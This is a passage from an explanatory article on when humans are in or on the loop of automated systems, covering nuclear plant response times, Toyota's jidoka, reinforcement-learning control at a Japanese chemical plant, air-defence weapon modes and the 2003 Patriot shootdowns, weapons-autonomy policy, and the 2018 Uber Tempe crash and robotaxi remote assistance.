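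Suppose the operators in the control room learn of a fault at minute 0 and, by a cautious estimate, will have understood it and chosen a response by minute 18. The designers still cannot count on any action before minute 30. If the action takes 8 minutes, it ends at minute 38, so the design is acceptable only if the safety system can start after minute 38 and still make the plant safe. If the operators needed 40 minutes to understand the fault, the designers would have to count from minute 40 instead.

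Regulators measure this period from different moments. ONR counts from when control room staff learn that a safety system is needed, while the Western European regulators' association counts from the event that causes the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. These periods apply to the accidents that a plant's designers plan for. When engineers estimate the probability of an accident, they use realistic response times instead.

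ONR allows operators to start a safety system before it starts automatically, and to step in if it fails. But they should not be able to disable or weaken a working system while a protection signal still requires it. Part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 after operators cut back emergency cooling that had started correctly. A misleading indication had convinced them that the reactor's cooling system held too much water.

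With a one-way override, operators cannot stop an unnecessary response triggered by a false protection signal. That risk is usually worth taking for a reactor, where an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money, but it would not be for the F-16's collision-avoidance system, where a false recovery could fly the aircraft into the ground.

ONR also accepts that half an hour is excessive for some simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already attending to the load, and the right response is always to stop. A shorter time is harder to justify for more complicated tasks. In 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified a problem, described in its *Item B-17*, with existing plants that relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. After a pipe broke, the crew in some reactors had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from injecting fresh water to recirculating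 it, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. The commission set out to develop a time criterion for such actions and to decide whether to require automation.

### Jidoka: stop and call someone

A factory that makes separate objects, such as car doors, is easier to pause than a process plant with a column full of boiling hydrocarbons, so it can use a simpler rule. Under jidoka, a principle of Toyota's production system, a machine that detects an abnormality stops and signals a worker. The worker fixes the immediate problem, and staff then look for its root cause to prevent a recurrence.

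The idea goes back to a loom by Sakichi Toyoda that stopped when a thread broke. Toyota writes "jidoka" like the Japanese word for automation, but replaces the character for "movement" with a similar one that means "work" and contains the element for "person". A common English translation is "automation with a human touch".

The weaver is on the loop while the loom runs and in the loop once it stops for a broken thread. But a process controller normally keeps running after an alarm until an operator acts or the safety system trips.

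Halting by default lets one person look after more machines. Suppose a thread breaks on each loom once every 50 minutes on average and takes 2 minutes to repair. One weaver could then tend up to 26 looms, by the simplest fan-out formula. Several may stop at once, but a waiting loom only loses production. If the looms kept running after a break, the weaver would have to keep inspecting them all and throw away any cloth woven since the break.

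Jidoka only works for faults that the machine can detect. A loom weaving the wrong pattern will keep running if no thread breaks, so Toyota also encourages workers to stop the line when they find a defect. Stopping can be expensive, because a factory that keeps few spare parts between stations soon has to halt the next station too. Toyota accepts this because a stopped line forces people to deal with the cause of the defect.

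A chemical plant has less reason to stop at every abnormality. A shutdown disturbs the units upstream and downstream, and the restart can take hours or days and carries its own risks. This makes operators reluctant to shut down even when they should, as happened at Milford Haven.

### Machine learning at the valves

The ENEOS Materials plant at Yokkaichi, Japan, has a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to be in the loop, adjusting two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID and APC had not fully solved this problem, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that the control-system maker Yokogawa sponsored.

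Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers trained it on a simulator of the plant. For six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The engineers then let it move the valves directly, which put the operators on the loop. It controlled the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no substandard product.

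Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional DCS control. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the plant's alarms and safety systems remained active throughout, so the plant would still have had protection if the AI failed. But without the AI, operators would have to adjust these valves by hand, a skill they no longer practised. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983.

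The operators were also unsure whether they were allowed to use the override. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, so the unbroken run depended on the operators' restraint as well as the AI's performance.

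The test then continued for about a year. Yokogawa (2023) reported that control remained stable and product quality good while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and that the plant used 40 percent less steam than under manual control. The 40 percent refers to the steam used to hold the liquid level, not the plant's total consumption. Two companies with an interest in the result made this before-and-after comparison, and it does not show how much better the AI was than the best possible conventional controller. Still, ENEOS has kept using the system for more than four years, which is good evidence that it is useful in routine production.

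It is less clear how well a single trained model copes with changes to the plant. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The company's later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two may refer to different shutdowns, but engineers did revise the model at least once.

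A larger deployment followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents control the removal of acidic gases from natural gas. Engineers introduced the agents in three phases, again after training them on a simulator, and connected them to the plant's existing control system to retain its safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial reductions of 10 to 15 percent in steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5 percent in electricity, along with a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". The evaluation was still under way, and Yokogawa did not specify in the announcement what operators could override. The decrease in intervention is an improvement if the process needed less of it, but intervention would also decrease if operators stopped paying attention.

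This kind of control is now an ordinary product. Yokogawa announced in a Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), that AI functions would be standard in its CENTUM control system from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the AI runs in the same field controllers as the conventional loops, and that operators monitor it from their usual station, as they would a PID loop.

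A familiar display makes the AI easier to watch, but operators may still find its actions hard to judge. An operator who sees a low temperature can usually guess which way a PID controller will move the steam valve. At Yokkaichi, operators saw the AI move valves in ways they did not expect and had to decide whether it had found a better method or made a mistake.

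## How is it done in weapons?

The crew of a warship under missile attack may have less than half a minute to decide what to do, whereas the operators at Yokkaichi had time to telephone a colleague before deciding whether to stop the AI. Several weapons built to defend against such attacks can be set either to wait for an operator's approval or to fire unless an operator stops them. The first setting puts the human in the loop and the second puts the human on the loop, so the terms describe a weapon's setting rather than the weapon itself.

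### Two settings in one weapon

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, which warships carry as a last defence against missiles and low-flying aircraft. In manual mode it finds a target, tracks it, assesses whether it is a threat and displays a "recommend fire" signal, but an operator has to fire the gun. In automatic mode it also fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. The operator can use an override to break off the attack.

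The automatic mode exists because there is so little time to respond. The search radar reaches about five nautical miles, or 9.3 kilometres. A cruise missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 31 seconds, and one flying at twice the speed of sound covers it in 14. The tracking radar reaches about one nautical mile, which the faster missile crosses in less than three seconds.

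Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to the ship's missiles and guns. Its operators write "doctrine statements", rules that tell the computer what to do automatically with targets that meet certain conditions. As a hypothetical example, a crew might set Aegis to engage anything within 20 kilometres that is faster than 250 metres a second, heading for the ship and not identified as friendly, and leave all other decisions to an officer. The crew would then be on the loop for a fast missile and in the loop for a slow aircraft at the same time.

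Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on it in the late 1970s. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so even a crew that approves every launch is on the loop after launch.

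| Weapon | When it waits for approval | When it fires unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | In manual mode | In automatic mode |
| Aegis | When no doctrine statement orders automatic fire at the target | When a doctrine statement orders automatic fire at the target |
| Patriot | In semi-automatic mode | In automatic mode |

Patriot's engineers adapted the rules for its automatic mode from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, Safeguard's users would have accepted a very high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar signals. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that intercepting such missiles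 is too fast and complicated for an operator to control each step, but thinks Patriot's apparent success made the Army trust the mode too much.

Hawley also criticises the mode as mostly all-or-none. It has few "decision leverage points", where an operator can influence how the computer conducts an engagement without stopping it altogether. An Aegis crew can limit automatic fire to particular kinds of target. A Patriot supervisor has fewer such options short of stopping the weapon, and so has to watch more closely.

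The two modes help explain why sources classify Patriot differently. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) collects public descriptions of 28 air defence systems. The Center for Strategic and International Studies called Patriot nearly autonomous, with a person needed only for the final launch decision, which fits the semi-automatic mode. Another source listed it among "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems", which fits the automatic mode. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, advertised a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", which mixes the two because a person who can only override is on the loop.

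Describing an operator as "on the loop" can also overstate the operator's power. Watts and Bode describe the operator of the Crotale NG, a French missile system, as on the loop with a time-limited veto. However, the evidence they quote is that the operator can override the software's choice of sensor, and switching from a radar to a camera does not stop a missile. Watts and Bode warn that public information on these systems is often vague or contradictory, and that the rules under which crews use them are uncertain.

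### A British Tornado, March 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March, Greenwich time. Both crew members died. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew and partly by whether they answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. When the Tornado began its descent, its path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew. The Tornado did not answer the IFF signal, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power, a fault the cockpit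 instruments might not have shown.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practised recognising generic threats, but had not concentrated on the threats Iraq posed or on spotting false alarms. The classification criteria were also too general, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

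The crew also had little outside information to check against the screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. They lacked the wider picture of air traffic, and nobody had loaded the codes for a second type of IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

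The Ministry of Defence's summary doesn't name the operating mode, but it states that the crew "launched the missile", which suggests that they approved the shot. Hawley's account suggests instead that Patriot was in automatic mode, because it describes a later decision to make launchers safe while the system "could remain" in that mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, likewise found that Patriot's operating protocol during the war was "largely automatic".

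If the crew approved the launch, they were in the loop and accepted a wrong classification, so requiring approval would not have saved the Tornado. If the Patriot was in automatic mode, they were on the loop and failed to stop the launch. In either case, they needed a reason to doubt the screen, and their training and equipment gave them few. US investigators found no negligence. They concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

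### A US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". In effect, this added an approval step to a weapon that otherwise fired by itself.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18 fighters were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes US Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and its command centre also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and decided it was a target. Each report made the operators more confident in the others.

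Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar and concludes that there was no ballistic missile. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report added little evidence.

Accounts of the order that followed also differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, according to which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". This is closer to Hawley's version, in which the tactical director at the centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found one of the F/A-18s instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

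On Hawley's account, the director was in the loop without knowing it. The batteries could not fire without the director's order, but the director did not mean it as permission to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. An approval step protects people only if the person giving approval understands what it will trigger. A warning such as "this order will cause an immediate launch" would have addressed that mistake more directly than having another person watch the radar.

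Once the missile was in the air, the operators were on the loop and could only abort it. An Army board later decided that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight bias, and The Washington Post quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What investigators wanted to change

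*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports 11 wartime engagements by US Patriot units. Nine intercepted ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,500. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a very rare mistake could make up a large share of engagements.

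As with the alarms for rare faults described earlier, most of a classifier's warnings can then be false even if it seldom makes a mistake. A crew trained to trust the classifier will shoot at everything it warns about.

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft. It asked for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted repairs to the encrypted IFF system, better sharing of information between air defence units and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The RAF's reviewers recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of any IFF failure.

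*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley's team recommended redesigning the operators' role and building more expert crews. The Defense Science Board wanted exercises that included confusing situations and surprises. Such exercises would help in either mode, because a crew must recognise a wrong classification whether its job is to withhold approval or to stop a launch.

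As a simpler, immediate remedy after the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled air defence operations, barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

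By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley still thought that training was too short and that operators changed jobs before becoming experts. Similar mistakes continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

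### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs special review. A developer therefore cannot avoid the review by promising that crews will normally use the semi-autonomous mode.

Three senior officials must review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, whether its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" and limits attacks to the time and area that commanders intend. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

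Some operator-supervised weapons skip this senior review. They must attack materiel, meaning equipment and not people, and must serve one of two purposes:

- defending bases with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defence;
- defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment.

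The first exemption follows the earlier argument from speed and covers uses like a warship's Phalanx. The second is harder to explain that way, because it protects machines with nobody aboard and does not require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming. The restriction to materiel also protects people less than it may seem to, because an aircraft is materiel and may have a crew, as the Tornado did.

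Exempt weapons still need ordinary approval, legal review and testing. The supervisor must be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, including when the weapon malfunctions. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform. They must also show the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers. They address the confusion over the F/A-18, because a director who could see that "ready" would lead to an automatic launch would have had a chance to give a different order.

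The directive sets no minimum time for intervening and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. It also does not require a supervisor for every autonomous weapon, since an unsupervised one can pass the senior review. Hawley found an older requirement for "positive human control" similarly vague, and observed that officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update, which gives the Pentagon an opportunity to be more specific.

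### The 2026 defence bill

The US Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put firmer requirements into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which it completed on 10 June. Under the draft, weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or terminate an action;
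- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a store of reports on failures and near misses. It would forbid the use of AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

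The draft goes further than the directive by making supervision a general design requirement. But a weapon that allows supervision may still operate with nobody watching it. Manual control is also an unreliable fail-safe for a drone that an enemy may jam. The drone needs a safe state it can enter on its own, such as calling off its attack. The records of target selection could be valuable even when intervention fails, because investigators could use them to establish what mode the weapon was in. The public record of the Tornado's loss leaves the weapon's mode unclear.

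The negotiated bill appeared in December as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its titles on procurement and research include sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. Neither title has a section whose heading indicates a general rule on supervising autonomous weapons. A later title could contain such a rule, so this does not show that negotiators dropped the committee's rules. Still, the June draft is evidence only of what the committee wanted, since Congress may not have agreed to keep it.

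### When is supervision enough?

Few people object to a human on the loop of a gun that shoots down missiles. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, Goalkeeper, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. The case for these guns is strong when a ship is alone at sea, because almost anything approaching it at the speed of sound is a threat, the target is usually a machine, and waiting for approval may get everyone aboard killed.

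Even Hawley, who opposed routine use of Patriot's automatic mode, supports a high degree of automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles. Operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed, and so could supervisors who trusted the machine too little to let it work. He objects to using the same mode when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. The appropriate degree of automation therefore depends on how reliably the weapon can distinguish its targets from everything else around it, as well as how fast they arrive.

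Attacks on people are harder to justify in this way. A commander who plans an attack can usually choose when to carry it out, which leaves more time for approval. Speed and direction may identify a missile, but they don't show whether a person is a soldier or a civilian, or is trying to surrender. A supervisor with a few seconds and a poor video image may not be able to tell either. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest, partly by requiring human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

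Soldiers guarding a base can also face a sudden attack, but they can often gain time with a fence, a warning or a clear area in front of the base, none of which slows a missile. Robotic sentry guns such as South Korea's Super aEgis II, which appears in SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), are meant for guarding places. It seems reasonable to require human approval before these guns fire, and to treat a lack of time as a problem for the base's designers to solve, at least until they have shown that they cannot.

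#### Approval can fail too

Requiring human approval does not guarantee a careful decision. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner with 290 people on board after mistaking it for an attacking Iranian fighter. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members misread the information and reported that it was descending towards them.

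In 2018, Israel's Iron Dome air defence system fired interceptors after misclassifying heavy machine-gun fire in Gaza as a missile launch. Watts and Bode quote the commander of Israel's air defences, who blamed an over-sensitive system rather than human error and said "we had five seconds to decide". A person who must approve a shot in five seconds can do little more than accept the computer's classification.

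Software that recommends targets can create the same problem even when no missile is incoming. An analyst or officer approves a proposed target, and somebody else may carry out the strike with an ordinary bomb. The weapon is not autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, because a person selects the target. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* compares the two technologies because both change the human role in decisions about force.

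In 2026, the US military used Palantir's Maven targeting system in Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It also described press accounts that attributed a strike on a school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

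A thousand targets a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each officer may have longer than that to approve a target, because several can work at once. If ten officers were on duty at all times and shared the targets equally, each would have about 14 minutes per target. Whether that is enough depends on what the officer has to check. Comparing coordinates with a list of protected sites can be done in 14 minutes, but finding out whether a building has changed its use since the last photograph may take hours. More time won't make the comparison reliable if the list is out of date.

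This failure differs from a supervisor's inability to stop a missile in time. The officer is in the loop and must approve each strike. The pressure comes from how many targets commanders want to strike, and they could reduce it by striking fewer or employing more reviewers. A rule that only required a human decision would leave that pressure in place. To address it, the rule would also need to specify what the officer must check and let them reject or postpone a target without having to meet a quota.

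### The Geneva talks

After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

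Weapons with an automatic mode that can be switched on and off will make any such text harder to write. A rule could apply to every weapon that has the mode, as the Pentagon's review does, or only to a weapon while the mode is on. Inspectors could check compliance with the first kind of rule by examining the weapon, but for the second they would need a trustworthy record of how its crew had set the controls during a battle.

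## How is it done in robots, driverless cars and software agents?

A Patriot crew usually chooses the weapon's mode before an attack, but mobile robots often change mode during a job. For example, a robot might cross an open yard by itself and then let a person steer it through a narrow doorway. Roboticists call this adjustable autonomy, or sliding autonomy, because the person's share of control can rise or fall. The person or the robot may make the change, or a rule may trigger it at a particular place or time.

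### Robots that change mode

NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which landed on Mars in 2004, could combine two ways of driving in one day. Where photographs showed the ground clearly, drivers on Earth planned every movement. For ground farther away, they gave the rover a destination and let it detect obstacles and choose a path. They could not stop the rover when it was about to make a mistake, because a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and they normally sent a whole day's commands at once. The drivers were in the loop for choosing the path only in the first part of the drive, although they set limits beforehand, such as how far the rover could tilt before it had to stop.

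Unmanned ships can change mode too. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) lists several schemes for classifying them. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping worldwide, defines four degrees of autonomy and accepts that a ship may use more than one on a single voyage. A crewless ship might leave port under remote control and then cross the open sea autonomously.

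Under a British code of practice, the level of control can differ between functions on the same ship. At the "delegated" level, the operator has a limited time to veto an action before the ship takes it. At the next level, "monitored", the ship acts and reports what it did, and the operator may watch. A monitored ship has a human on the loop only if the operator can also stop it.

Designers can make it easier for a person to take control from a machine than to hand control to it. Uber did this in a test car that it ran in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator in the driver's seat switched the software on by pulling up a knob and then pressing a button behind it, and could do so only on a route that Uber had mapped. To take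 control back, the operator only had to brake, steer, accelerate or push the knob down.

The software could also hand over control to the operator. If the car was about to leave the mapped area, the software sounded an alert. If the operator didn't respond, it sounded another and began to slow the car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging. She took control 3 seconds later and switched the software back on 10 seconds after that. About 19 minutes later, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

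### What the driving levels say about the loop

Carmakers describe automation with six levels from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. The table matches them to the loop terms.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the person must do | Person's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Gives warnings or basic help | Drive | In the loop |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed in some situations | Watch constantly and correct mistakes | On the loop |
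| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions, and may demand a takeover | Be ready to take over within a set time | On the loop while the car drives, in the loop once it needs them to continue |
| 4 | Drives itself on certain roads and in certain conditions, and reaches a safe state alone | Nothing | On the loop if somebody can watch and stop it, otherwise out of the loop |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing | As for level 4 |

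The main change between levels 2 and 3 is that the driver may stop watching the road. At level 4, the driver is no longer the backup. In heavy fog, a level 3 car can require the driver to take over, and its design may rely on the driver doing so. A level 4 car has to park or stop safely even if everyone inside is asleep.

The SAE levels don't match the loop terms exactly, because the levels describe what a person has to do and the loop terms describe what a person can do. A level 4 car can have a human on the loop if it has a brake pedal, but not if it has no controls or remote link. A level applies to a car only while a particular feature is running, so the same car might be at level 4 in a city centre and at level 0 on a farm track, where its owner has to drive.

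Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, add that neither the SAE levels nor the ten-level scale draws a clear line between automated and autonomous machines. They also contrast the US Department of Defense, which insists on human judgment over autonomous weapons, with the Department of Transportation, whose guidance no longer assumes that a car needs a human driver. Much therefore depends on whether a driverless car can reach a safe state alone.

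Test cars fit the levels particularly badly. Uber was designing its car to drive itself completely along a fixed route, which would have put it above level 2. But the software was unfinished, so the operator had to watch the road constantly and intervene in emergencies, as a level 2 driver does.

### Tempe, 2018

The car was a Volvo SUV with sensors and software that Uber had added. At 9:58 pm it was travelling at about 45 miles an hour (72 kilometres an hour) when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road from the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

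| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes this to "other", standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes it to "vehicle", standing still | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
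| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", standing still | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the "bicycle" will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and suppresses braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
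| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was still travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Several seconds of positions would have shown the woman moving steadily across the road. Instead, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object and predicted that she would stand still or travel along her lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

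At 1.2 seconds, the software detected an emergency and began what Uber called "action suppression". It held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

If the car could still avoid a collision after the delay, it would brake as hard as its settings allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. The settings also let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have taken 1.4 seconds, so even without the delay the car could not have reached full braking in the 1.2 seconds that remained.

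The Volvo had its own emergency braking, a largely independent safeguard that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, without fully replacing it, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

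That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records contained no interaction near the time of the crash. She looked down at the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

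The operator could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. She had a clear line of sight when the sensors first detected the woman, about 107 metres ahead. If the operator had taken 2.5 seconds to react, the car would have travelled about 50 metres at that speed, then about 22 metres under hard braking, and stopped with about 35 metres to spare. The alert gave her only 0.2 seconds, which was too little time to help an operator who needed it.

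The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against complacency. In autumn 2017, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, because a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, which had been the second person's job. That person might also have noticed a colleague watching television. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

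When Uber resumed testing that December, it had removed the braking delay, changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had also cut the maximum test speed to 25 miles an hour.

### Advice from a distant office

Many driverless cars now operate without anyone in the driver's seat. When one of these cars meets a situation it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can contact a person in an office that may be thousands of kilometres away. The industry calls this remote assistance.

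In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote operators. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that a truck that gets no answer should do something safe by itself, such as pull off the freeway. May Mobility's staff can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but these must also pass the vehicle's own safety check. Tesla's staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

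Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its approach in *Advice, not control* (2026) and in more detail in its letter to Markey. Staff do not watch cars continuously. Instead, a car sends a request, and the assistant who answers it then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. Some requests are simple questions, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. For harder ones, the assistant may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving or waiting under its own control and can reject the suggestion. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

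Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, they had never used it outside training.

Unlike the operator in Tempe, an assistant can't notice that a car is about to make a mistake unless the car has contacted them, so they are not on the loop for its ordinary driving. When the car is stuck and needs advice to continue, the assistant is in the loop. Often, though, the car could have gone ahead without the advice and may ignore it. Waymo can also order cars to pull over, which puts its operations staff on the loop for the fleet even if nobody is watching a particular car.

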